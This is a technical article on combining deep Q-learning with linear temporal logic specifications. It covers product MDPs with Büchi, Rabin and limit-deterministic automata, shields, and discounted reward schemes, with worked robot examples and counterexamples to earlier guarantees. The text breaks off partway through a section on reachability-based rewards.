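# Deep Q-learning with formal specification guarantees in Markov decision processes

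## Q-learning, temporal logic and what a guarantee can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates how much reward will follow each available action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Deep Q-learning stores these estimates in a neural network, so it can be used when there are too many possible situations to list, as with camera images.

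High reward is an average over many runs, so an agent can earn it and still break a rule that applies to every run. A delivery robot that cuts across a stairwell and falls once in a thousand trips may earn more reward than one that goes round. The designer can add a penalty for falling, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped experimenting and acts on its best knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. Formal specification, a practice from hardware and software verification, lets the designer write the rule in a logic with an exact meaning, so that whether a run obeys it is a yes-or-no question. Such a rule is difficult to combine with Q-learning, which maximises a sum of numbers and has no built-in way to use a logical formula.

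### The decision process and the Q-function

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state and a transition function P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A labelled MDP adds a function L that gives the basic facts true in each state, such as "charger" or "hazard", and a specification can refer only to these facts. *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020) assumes that the learner initially knows neither P nor L.

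A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one always picks the same action there. If the agent receives reward $r_n$ at step n, its discounted return is $\sum_n \gamma^n r_n$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

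$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

When rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions, there is an optimal stationary deterministic policy, which takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

Q-learning approaches $Q^*$ without a model of the environment. It keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair and, after each step, moves the entry for the pair just tried towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state:

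$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists in full the conditions under which the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability one: the MDP is finite, its rewards are bounded, the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes α for each pair have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Setting α = 1/n at the n-th visit satisfies the last condition, which ensures that the steps are large enough to undo any bad starting value and shrink fast enough for the noise to die out.

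The condition on visits is easy to break. Learners commonly explore with an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) shows that if the environment contains a set of states that the learner can enter but never leave, every state-action pair outside this trap gets only finitely many visits. A pit is such a trap unless someone lifts the robot out and restarts it. Convergence in the limit also guarantees little about any actual training run. In a six-state example from *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023), with γ = 0.8, the output of standard Q-learning was still useless after a million samples.

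### From a table to a neural network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes screen images as input and has one output per action. Training reduces the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

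Here θ denotes the weights being trained and θ⁻ the weights used to compute the target, which the gradient step treats as constants. DQN stabilizes training with a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and each update uses a random batch of them so that the network does not train on long stretches of nearly identical experience. In the Atari experiments, each batch contained 32 transitions drawn from the last million frames. The target network, added in the 2015 version of DQN, is a separate copy of the network with weights θ⁻, which are updated only at intervals.

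The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning relies on each update changing only one entry, and on the Bellman equation, read as an operation on whole tables, shrinking the largest error by a factor of γ. A network shares its weights among all states, so correcting one value shifts others. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use a classic example with two states to explain how the values can diverge. All rewards are zero, and the first state leads to the second. A single weight w gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w, so the correct answer is w = 0. Updating only the first state pulls w towards 2γw. The change is proportional to (2γ − 1)w, so a nonzero w moves away from zero whenever γ is above one half. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows without bound, by 8 per cent at every update.

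The example depends on the combination of three conditions, known as the "deadly triad": function approximation, targets computed from the learner's own estimates (bootstrapping), and training on a different mix of states from the one the policy would visit (off-policy learning). DQN meets all three. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows that learning can diverge even with a single state and a single action. With a feature value of 10, γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, each update multiplies the weight by −4. Any step size below 0.2 would prevent this divergence, whereas a tabular learner would not diverge even at 0.5.

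Target networks help, but they do not always prevent divergence. In the two-state example they only slow it. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves that Q-learning with linear approximators converges if the interval between copies to the target network is long enough, the step size is in range, and products of matrices from a certain family, taken in any order, shrink in the long run. In general, though, the equation that the method is meant to solve may have no solution.

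Deep Q-learning has been more stable in practice than theory guarantees. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 settings of DQN and its variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. With their rewards and discount factor, no true value could exceed 100. Many runs produced estimates far above that, but many of these later came back down and none grew without bound.

Positive theorems also exist for deep networks, but they require restrictive assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 convergence result for DQN that requires the true Q-function to lie within the class of functions the network can represent. In *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) bound the error after a finite number of samples. They assume a fixed policy for collecting data, a Bellman operator with a simple enough structure, and replay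 batches whose internal correlations fade exponentially. DQN's standard way of sampling the buffer makes the last condition hard to meet. Their bound also applies to the error averaged over a reference distribution of states and actions. This is enough for a score but not for a rule such as "never enter the hazard", because the average error can be small even when the error is large in the few states next to the hazard.

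### Four formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses requirements on infinite runs. A formula combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, "next" (X) and "until" (U). X φ holds if φ holds at the following step. φ U ψ holds if ψ becomes true at some step and φ holds at every step before that. We can then define "eventually" (F φ) as "true until φ", and "always" (G φ) as "not eventually not φ". Four patterns cover much of what designers ask for.

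| Task | Formula | Meaning for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | G ¬hazard | The robot is never in the hazard. |
| Reach | F shelf | The robot gets to the shelf at some step. |
| Reach in order | F (shelf ∧ F desk) | The robot gets to the shelf, and to the desk after that. |
| Visit forever | G F charger | At every step, a visit to the charger still lies ahead. |

A formula can require less than the designer intended. The formula for order allows a visit to the desk before the shelf, as long as the desk is visited again after the shelf. The formula (¬desk U shelf) ∧ F desk forbids the early visit. G F charger sets no deadline, so the gaps between visits to the charger can grow without limit.

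"Avoid" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens and any violation shows after finitely many steps. The other three are liveness properties, which require something good to happen. No finite stretch of a run can refute them, because the good thing might still happen later. "Reach the target within 30 minutes", an example from Könighofer and colleagues, is a safety property because the deadline makes any failure visible after finite time. A device that watches the agent and blocks moves can enforce G ¬hazard, but it cannot establish by watching that the robot will keep visiting its charger. The requirement "never enter the hazard and keep returning to the charger", G ¬hazard ∧ G F charger, combines a safety property with a liveness property.

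Each run either satisfies a formula or does not, and a policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that a run under it satisfies the formula. Authors differ on how high this probability must be before they call the policy satisfying. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) aim for probability one in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. Hasanbeig's formal definition requires only a probability above zero, so a robot that ends up in the hazard in 99 runs out of 100 would pass. His learning method, however, aims to maximize the probability.

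### Why order needs memory

A robot starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with the shelf on the left and the desk on the right. To carry out "shelf, then desk", it must go left from the middle cell the first time and right the second time. A reward that depends only on the current cell and move cannot specify this task, because some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal for such a reward. That policy makes the same move in the middle cell every time, so the robot shuttles between the middle and the shelf or between the middle and the desk. The Q-table has the same limitation, because it has one entry for "left from the middle" and one for "right from the middle", whatever the robot has done before. Choosing left or right with equal probability in the middle cell would eventually complete the task, but half of all runs would reach the desk first, which the stricter formula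 forbids.

Adding one bit that records whether the robot has been to the shelf solves the problem. The middle cell becomes two states with separate entries, and the designer can reward reaching the desk only when the bit is set. For an arbitrary LTL formula, an automaton, which is a finite-state machine built from the formula, supplies the necessary memory. The learner then works on the product MDP, whose states are pairs of environment state and automaton state. A deep network still needs this memory. Mnih and colleagues gave theirs the last four frames as input, which would not show an earlier visit to the shelf unless there was some visible sign of it, such as a parcel in the robot's gripper.

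### Five claims that go by the name of guarantee

Optimality in the limit concerns the policy that learning eventually reaches. Sadigh and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, then any method that maximises their reward will find such a policy, provided that the discount factor γ is close enough to one and the penalty for forbidden states is large enough. They prove that suitable values exist but do not show how to calculate them. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) also consider formulas that no policy can satisfy with certainty, and prove that their learner approaches the maximum probability of satisfaction in finite MDPs. Both results assume that the learner reaches the optimum, which requires the infinitely many visits and shrinking step sizes described above. Neither result guarantees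 safe behaviour during training, and tabular Q-learning is slow when the discount factor is near one.

A claim that no violation occurs at any step has different requirements. It covers only safety properties and relies on a model that includes everything the environment might do, without probabilities. An action counts as safe if the agent can avoid a violation afterwards whatever the environment does. A shield, a component between the agent and the environment, blocks all other actions. The run must start in a state from which safety is still possible. The claim doesn't depend on the Q-function, so it holds even if the network is badly trained. It fails if the model omits something relevant, and Könighofer and colleagues state that such guarantees are always relative to the model.

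If no action is safe against every possible event, one can instead bound the probability of a violation. This requires transition probabilities, or at least trustworthy bounds on them, and usually a finite horizon. The bound means little unless it specifies a number of steps, because a risk of one in a thousand per step becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation over a thousand independent steps, and a certainty over an infinite run.

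The probabilities often come from data. Under a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, the result is then within a stated error with at least a stated probability, which allows for an unlucky sample. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe an earlier method that estimates the transition probabilities from experience and computes, for a fixed number of steps, a value within a stated error of the satisfaction probability. Another method they discuss handles unbounded runs but requires the smallest transition probability in advance. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because no realistic sample can distinguish a transition of probability zero from one of probability one in a billion, and over an infinite run that difference can determine whether the robot ends up in the hazard. The samples must also come from the environment in which the policy will run.

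Verifying a finished policy does not depend on how it was learned. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has no choices left in it. Sadigh and colleagues check their results this way, using standard graph algorithms to find the sets of states in which the chain eventually stays for good. In a finite chain, checking whether the formula holds with probability one requires knowing only which transitions are possible, while computing any other satisfaction probability requires the exact transition probabilities. The result applies only to the policy that was checked and no longer holds after further training. For a Q-network, the checker must also establish which action the network selects in every reachable state, either one by one or for whole regions at once.

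These claims come from lines of work that developed partly separately. Earlier researchers used methods from probabilistic model checking to synthesise policies from a known MDP. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues removed the need to know the transition probabilities beforehand, though their tabular algorithm still estimated them. Neural versions and shields followed from 2017 and 2018. Hasanbeig and colleagues dropped the estimation step and used a neural network to extend the approach to continuous states, where they offer experiments but no proof. Early shields for learners dealt with deterministic systems, and later ones with MDPs in which other agents also move.

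## Combining the environment with an automaton

The corridor robot needed one bit of memory to carry out "shelf, then desk". A translation program can determine the memory needed for any LTL formula by building an automaton that reads a run's labels one at a time.

As an example, a robot moves around a building with four rooms. One room has the charger, one is a hazard, and rooms A and B are empty. The east door of A leads to the charger and the east door of B leads to the hazard. Two more doors join A to B and the charger room to the hazard. The robot starts in A and must keep returning to the charger without ever entering the hazard, written as the formula G ¬hazard ∧ G F charger. At each step the robot can stay put, which always works, or try a door, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was.

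### From the formula to three states

A program that translates formulas into automata has to determine what a formula still requires partway through a run. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues do this in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* by rewriting the formula after every label. "Eventually ψ" stays until ψ has come true, then drops out. "Always ψ" stays permanently, and every step adds a new copy of ψ that the run must satisfy. For the robot's formula, these rules produce only three different formulas, which become the states of the automaton.

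| State | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Next state after "charger" | After "hazard" | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The original formula, and F charger | Charged | Failed | Waiting |
| Charged | The original formula | Charged | Failed | Waiting |
| Failed | "False", which no run satisfies | Failed | Failed | Failed |

An infinite run has no last state to inspect, so the automaton needs another test for success. A Büchi automaton has a set F of accepting states. If inf(r) is the set of automaton states that occur infinitely often in run r, the automaton accepts r when

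$$\mathrm{inf}(r)\cap F\neq\emptyset.$$

Here F contains only "charged". If the robot visits the charger a thousand times and then settles in room B, the automaton stays in "waiting" from then on and rejects the run. The automaton could start in either "waiting" or "charged", because acceptance doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run. We start it in "waiting".

### Twelve pairs and one run

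The product MDP pairs each of the four rooms with each of the three automaton states. When the robot takes action a, the room changes with its usual probability and the automaton reads the label of the room that the robot enters. If δ(q, L(s′)) is the automaton's next state, then

$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),\,a,\,(s',\delta(q,L(s')))\big)=P(s,a,s'),$$

and every other transition has probability zero.

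Trying the east door of A therefore leads from (A, waiting) to (charger, charged) with probability 0.9 and back to (A, waiting) with probability 0.1. Only seven of the twelve pairs can occur.

| Room | Waiting | Charged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | Never occurs | Only after a visit to the hazard |
| B | Occurs | Never occurs | Only after a visit to the hazard |
| Charger | Never occurs | Occurs, accepting | Only after a visit to the hazard |
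| Hazard | Never occurs | Never occurs | Occurs |

Suppose the robot visits B, returns to A and then moves back and forth between A and the charger. The product passes through (A, waiting), (B, waiting), (A, waiting), (charger, charged), (A, waiting), (charger, charged) and so on. The accepting pair keeps recurring, so the run satisfies the formula. If the robot instead goes from B through the hazard to the charger, it ends up in (charger, failed), and nothing it does afterwards can make the run satisfy the formula.

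A model checker, a program that verifies a known model, can treat all such pairs alike. In *MoChiBA*, Sickert and Křetínský describe one that merges them into a single trap state, which would leave four states here. For a learner, the failed pairs are the kind of trap that stops tabular Q-learning from visiting every state infinitely often, even though the robot can drive out of the hazard. For cases where nobody can return the robot to its starting point, Sadigh and colleagues periodically reset only the automaton, so learning can continue from the robot's current position.

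As long as the robot avoids the hazard, each room occurs with only one automaton state, so this automaton adds no memory that would help the robot choose a door. It only marks visits to the charger and records failure. The robot would need memory if it had to keep visiting two places. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, show a two-state automaton for G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c. It is small because it marks transitions instead of states as accepting and has two accepting sets, one for a and one for b. A run must use transitions from both sets infinitely often, a requirement called a generalized Büchi condition. However, the automaton's only live state does not record whether the robot visited a or b last, so a deterministic policy could get stuck as the corridor robot did. Oura and colleagues add one bit per accepting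 set and clear the bits once the run has hit every set. They prove that the enlarged automaton accepts exactly the same runs.

Authors differ on when the automaton reads a label. Sadigh and colleagues use the label of the state that the agent leaves, so the automaton lags one step behind and the pair (hazard, waiting) can occur briefly. If the automaton reads the label of the state that the agent enters, it avoids the lag but skips the starting state, whose label the designer must supply separately. Either convention works over an infinite run if the program uses it consistently.

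### When "forever" has to begin at some point

Suppose the robot should eventually stay at the charger forever. The formula for this is F G charger ("eventually always charger"), and no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it.

Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs in which the robot eventually stays in the charger room forever. If the automaton reads "charger" at every step, the run satisfies the formula, so it reaches an accepting state after finitely many steps. If the robot then leaves the room for one step and returns for good, the run still satisfies the formula, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. The earlier part of its path stays the same because the automaton is deterministic. Repeating this detour each time the automaton reaches an accepting state produces a run that visits accepting states infinitely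 often. The automaton therefore accepts this run, even though the robot never stays in the charger room for good.

A stronger acceptance condition solves the problem. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets (G₁, B₁), …, (Gₖ, Bₖ), and accepts a run if for at least one pair

$$\mathrm{inf}(r)\cap G_i\neq\emptyset\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{inf}(r)\cap B_i=\emptyset.$$

For F G charger, two states are enough, "in" and "out", with the single pair ({in}, {out}). The pair requires the robot to be in the charger room infinitely often and outside it only finitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, and Sadigh and colleagues used such an automaton to build their product.

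A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) keeps the simpler Büchi condition and allows a limited amount of choice instead. Its states are divided into an initial part without accepting states and an accepting part, where each label leads to exactly one next state and no transition leads back to the initial part. In the construction by Sickert and colleagues, the only choice is when to jump from the initial part to the accepting part, and to which state. These jumps, called ε-transitions, change the automaton state without reading a label. For F G charger, the initial part is a single state, "undecided", where the automaton can stay under any label. A jump leads to the accepting state "committed", from which any label other than "charger" leads to "failed". Jumping amounts to guessing that the robot will be at the charger from now on.

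In the product, each jump becomes an extra action that leaves the robot where it is and changes the automaton state with probability one. A Q-network needs one more output for each of these actions.

This use of guesses is not safe for every LDBA. Suppose a coin toss comes next and the formula allows either result. An automaton that must jump to a "heads" part or a "tails" part before the toss still accepts every run, because one of the two jumps always matches the result. A policy must choose one jump before the toss, so it succeeds only half the time, although the true satisfaction probability is one.

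Sickert and colleagues prove that their construction avoids this loss, so the highest probability of success in the product equals the highest satisfaction probability in the original MDP. In their proof, the policy waits to jump until the run has entered a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, which happens with probability one under a fixed policy. At that point, each "always" requirement in the formula either holds already or never will, so the policy can make the right jump. Staying in the initial part until then does not lower the probability of success. If the robot jumps in room A just before trying the east door, it fails whenever the door fails, which happens one time in ten. If it first enters the charger room, then jumps and stays put, it succeeds with certainty.

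Sickert and Křetínský's model checker uses the same fact to save work by creating jumps only in parts of the model where some policy can keep the run forever. Finding those parts requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a learner does not know at first. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses a simpler filter that needs only the current label. It disables a jump if that label would make the jump fail immediately.

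### Tracking the automaton during learning

A learner never has to build the whole product, which a model checker stores. As Jackermeier and Abate explain, the program keeps only the current automaton state and updates it from the labels. At each step, the program appends the automaton state to the environment state, and the learner picks an action based on both. After an ordinary action, the environment returns a new state, and the program uses that state's label to look up the next automaton state in the transition table. A jump changes only the automaton state.

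This loop doesn't use transition probabilities, so it works in an unknown environment and with continuous states or camera images, where it would be impossible to list all the pairs of environment and automaton states. The automaton must keep running after training because the trained policy needs the automaton's state as an input. A stationary policy on the product is therefore a policy with finite memory in the original environment.

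Tracking saves storage, but the learner still has to find out what to do in each pair. Sadigh and colleagues reduce this work by using the fact that the automaton does not affect how the environment moves. Trying the east door of A has the same outcomes whether the automaton is in "waiting" or "failed", so one attempt updates the probability estimates for every pair that contains A. This works directly only for a learner that estimates transition probabilities.

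### What the labels and observations must provide

The automaton's only input is the labels of the environment's states. Jackermeier and Abate assume access to the labelling function. The learner does not need to know this function in advance, but it must receive the correct label for every state it enters. If a detector misses the hazard, the automaton stays in "waiting", and a run that broke the rule can still count as a success.

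Even rare labelling errors can decide the outcome of an infinite run. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "charger" with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of other steps. It will then do so infinitely often with probability one, so a robot that stays in room B forever passes the test for G F charger. If the detector instead falsely reports "hazard" at the same rate, every policy ends in "failed" with probability one. A proof about the product therefore applies only to the reported labels, which may differ from what is actually in the rooms.

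The learner must also be able to observe the environment state. If rooms A and B look identical to the robot's camera, the learner observes the same image paired with "waiting" in both, but going east leads to the charger from one and to the hazard from the other. The automaton doesn't distinguish the rooms either, because neither has a label that would tell them apart.

*Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumption that a state always has the same label. Each state instead has a probability distribution over labels, which can represent an area that rain sometimes makes impassable. The agent still observes its true state and current label, so the model covers a changing environment but not a faulty detector.

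### How large the automaton becomes

The rewriting method gives an upper bound on the number of states. Each rewritten formula is a Boolean combination of parts of the original, and n parts have at most $2^{2^n}$ different combinations, which is doubly exponential in n. The robot's formula has five parts (G ¬hazard, ¬hazard, G F charger, F charger and charger), so the bound is more than four billion, although only three formulas occur.

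For some formulas, growth on this scale is unavoidable. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) translates LTL to deterministic Rabin automata and LDBAs whose size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no translation can do better in the worst case. The best proven bounds for earlier direct translations of full LTL to Rabin automata were triply exponential. The limited nondeterminism of LDBAs doesn't remove the worst case, since Sickert and colleagues construct formulas whose length grows with n² and whose smallest LDBA has at least $2^{2^n}$ states.

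LDBAs have a provable size advantage on the fragment LTL\GU, in which no "until" appears inside an "always". "Eventually" does not count as an "until" here, so the robot's formula belongs to the fragment. Sickert and Křetínský cite a 2015 translation by Kini and Viswanathan that produces LDBAs of only exponential size for this fragment, while deterministic Rabin automata can be doubly exponential. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the exponential bound to the construction by Sickert and colleagues, but Sickert and colleagues leave open whether their construction can achieve it.

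Sickert and colleagues also measured automaton sizes, giving each tool five minutes and 4 GB of memory per formula. They compared their LDBAs with Rabin automata from Rabinizer, which translates formulas directly, and from ltl2dstar, which first builds a nondeterministic automaton and then makes it deterministic.

| Formula | LDBA states | Rabin states, Rabinizer | Rabin states, ltl2dstar |
|---|---|---|---|
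| If G F aᵢ for all of i = 1 to 4, then G F bᵢ for all of i = 1 to 4 | 6 | 5 | 129 |
| G F aᵢ ∨ F G bᵢ, for both i = 1 and 2 | 5 | 13 | 4,385 |
| G F aᵢ ∨ F G bᵢ, for all of i = 1 to 3 | 9 | 198 | Ran out of time or memory |
| G F (F a ∨ G X b ∨ F G (a ∨ X X b)) | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| (G F a₁) U G ((G F a₀) U X X b) | 28 | 33 | 109,839 |
| Total for 359 formulas from earlier collections | 9,518 | 10,616 | 382,350 |

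Each total leaves out one or two formulas on which the tool ran out of time or memory. The LDBA is much smaller for some formulas, but over the whole collection the LDBAs are only about 10 per cent smaller than Rabinizer's automata, and for one formula in the table the LDBA is the largest of the three. The comparison also somewhat favours the LDBAs, because many of them have several accepting sets. The nine-state LDBA has three, and the bits that Oura and colleagues add could multiply its size by up to seven, to 63 states.

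Each state of the product pairs an environment state with an automaton state, so the product has at most as many states as the two state counts multiplied together. In a warehouse with 10,000 cells, the formula in the second row gives up to 50,000 pairs with the LDBA, 130,000 with Rabinizer's automaton and nearly 44 million with the one from ltl2dstar. A learner that tracks the automaton's state stores only the pairs it visits, but the convergence proof for tabular Q-learning still requires it to try every action infinitely often in every pair that can occur.

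## Rewards that make the learner satisfy the formula

A run on the product MDP satisfies the formula when it visits accepting states infinitely often. If the reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state and 0 otherwise, Q-learning maximises the discounted number of visits, which is not the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the formula.

### Why counting visits fails

Suppose a robot must keep returning to a charger, G F charger, and can choose between a loop and a gamble. Loop A brings it to the charger at step 10 and every 10 steps after that, without fail. Gamble B is a one-way door. With probability 0.5 it leads to a room where the robot can sit at a charger at every step, and otherwise to a room with no charger and no exit. A satisfies the formula with probability one, B with probability 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, their values are

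$$V_A=\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 0.54,\qquad V_B=0.5\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=4.5.$$

The learner chooses B, and moving γ closer to one does not change this. The ratio of B's value to A's falls from more than eight towards five, but no lower, because B averages 0.5 visits per step and A only 0.1. A learner that maximises the average reward per step, without discounting, makes the same mistake.

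Whether a run satisfies the formula depends only on whether the visits ever stop. A suitable reward must therefore give every endless series of visits roughly the same total, however far apart the visits are.

### Two discount factors

Such a reward appears in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019). In an accepting state the learner receives $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts the future by $\gamma_B$. In every other state it receives nothing and discounts by γ. The return from step t is then

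$$G_t=\begin{cases}1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B\,G_{t+1} & \text{in an accepting state}\\ \gamma\,G_{t+1} & \text{in any other state.}\end{cases}$$

The return always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when every state is accepting. Both discount factors must approach one, but γ must do so much faster:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}=0.$$

Setting $1-\gamma_B=\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ satisfies this condition, for example.

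With γ = 0.999 and $\gamma_B$ = 0.97, the value v of loop A when the robot has just reached the charger satisfies v = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.999⁹ × v, so v is about 0.78. At the start, ten steps earlier, A is worth about 0.77. B is worth 0.5 × 0.999, or about 0.50, so the learner now chooses A. If the two discount factors were equal, each return would be 1 − γ times the old one, and the learner would choose B as before.

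These settings do not work for every loop. If A's loop took 31 steps, A would be worth 0.496, slightly less than B. With γ = 0.99999 and $\gamma_B$ = 0.99, the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, A is worth more than B for loops of up to nearly 1,000 steps. A designer who does not know how long the robot needs between visits cannot tell whether either choice of settings is good enough.

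### Why the values approach probabilities

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy that depends only on the current product state, each state's value approaches the probability of satisfying the formula from that state as γ approaches one. Under such a policy, a run in a finite product eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting.

If that set contains an accepting state, the run returns to it again and again. Let n be the average number of other steps between returns. The value of that accepting state is then at least

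$$\frac{1}{1+n\,\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}-n(1-\gamma)}.$$

For loop A, n is 9, and the bound nearly equals the true value of 0.78. Under the limit condition, the fraction in the denominator goes to 0, so the value approaches 1. The steps before the run reaches the set also reduce the value, but this effect disappears as γ approaches 1.

If the set contains no accepting state, the run can collect reward only before entering it. If entering the set takes m steps on average, the expected return is at most $1-\gamma_B^{\,m}$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma_B$ approaches 1. In this limit, satisfying runs count as 1 and failing runs as 0, so the expected return equals the satisfaction probability.

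The designer does not have to take γ to the limit, because some threshold below one is enough. A finite product has finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, so there is a smallest nonzero difference d between two of their satisfaction probabilities. Once every policy's value is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability. However, the threshold depends on d and on the waiting times n and m, which depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

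The two discount factors cause errors in opposite directions. Long waits between visits lower the estimated value of a good policy, though less so when $\gamma$ is closer to one. Temporary success inflates the value of a bad policy. For example, a policy that spends 100 steps in a row at the charger and then gets stuck elsewhere for good has a satisfaction probability of zero, but with $\gamma_B$ = 0.97 its value is about 0.95, higher than that of A or B. Raising $\gamma_B$ to 0.9999 cuts this value to about 0.01, but $\gamma$ must then be even closer to one to keep A ahead of B.

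### What the experiments cost

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method with tabular Q-learning in a small grid, where the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. It had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell without entering an unsafe one. From one corner, the shortest route carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy took a different route that reached safety with probability one.

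The product had only 80 states, but training took 10 million steps, in 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each. In a second test, the robot had to check on a baby, return to its charger, fetch an adult if the baby woke up, and avoid a danger zone. The automaton for this task had 47 states, the product had 940, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps.

In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) object that methods of this kind usually come with a proof that suitable parameters exist, or with needlessly strict bounds on them, and that it is unclear how to choose the parameters even with some knowledge of the environment. They also criticise earlier experiments for judging policies by inspecting learned values or comparing rewards. Both can mislead when the parameters are wrong, as with the policy that looks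 95 per cent successful but always fails. They instead use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that each learned policy satisfies the formula. This requires a known model, so it works for benchmarks but not for an unknown environment.

Their own method adds a counter to the product that records the number of accepting visits up to a fixed maximum. They also derive tighter bounds on the parameters, though these still depend on the environment. Shao (2025), in his thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still describes earlier methods with optimality guarantees as impractical, because it is unclear how to choose their parameters and they need a lot of data.

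### Rewards and penalties from a Rabin automaton

The earlier reward by Sadigh and colleagues uses the pairs of a Rabin automaton. The method trains one policy for each pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ), with a positive reward in the good states Gᵢ and a penalty in the bad states Bᵢ. According to their theorem, if any policy can satisfy the formula with probability one, at least one of the trained policies does, given a large enough discount factor and penalty.

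Loop A and gamble B are a counterexample to this theorem. For G F charger, a Rabin automaton needs only one pair, and its set of bad states is empty, so the penalty never applies. A robot that loses the gamble receives zero reward forever. B still has at least five times the value of A for every discount factor, although A satisfies the formula with certainty. The penalty would help if losing the gamble put the robot in a hazard that the formula forbids, since a large enough penalty would then outweigh the extra visits.

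Formulas with several pairs cause another problem when a separate policy is trained for each pair. Suppose the robot must eventually stay in the library forever or in the workshop forever. A lift takes it to one of the two with equal probability, where it stays, so taking the lift satisfies the formula with certainty. A ramp leads to the library with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a locked cellar, and a second ramp does the same for the workshop. The policy trained for the library pair takes the first ramp, because the lift reaches the library with probability only 0.5. The policy for the workshop pair takes the second ramp for the same reason, so both policies fail 40 per cent of the time.

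According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the method. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute the failures to parts of the product where a run can stay forever without being accepted, and to formulas with several pairs, both illustrated here. They also raise the first objection against the original LDBA reward, which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening proposed in 2018. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim a proof of optimality for their later work, but Shao and Kwiatkowska list it among methods with empirical results, not among those with guarantees for full LTL.

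### Reaching a target instead of visiting forever

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) replaces the infinite task with reaching a single target state, which it adds to the product. Every accepting transition leads to the target with probability $1-\zeta$, and the probability of each of its other destinations is multiplied by $\zeta$. A run that would take $b$ accepting transitions reaches the target with probability $1-\zeta^b$, and a run that would take infinitely many reaches it with probability 1.

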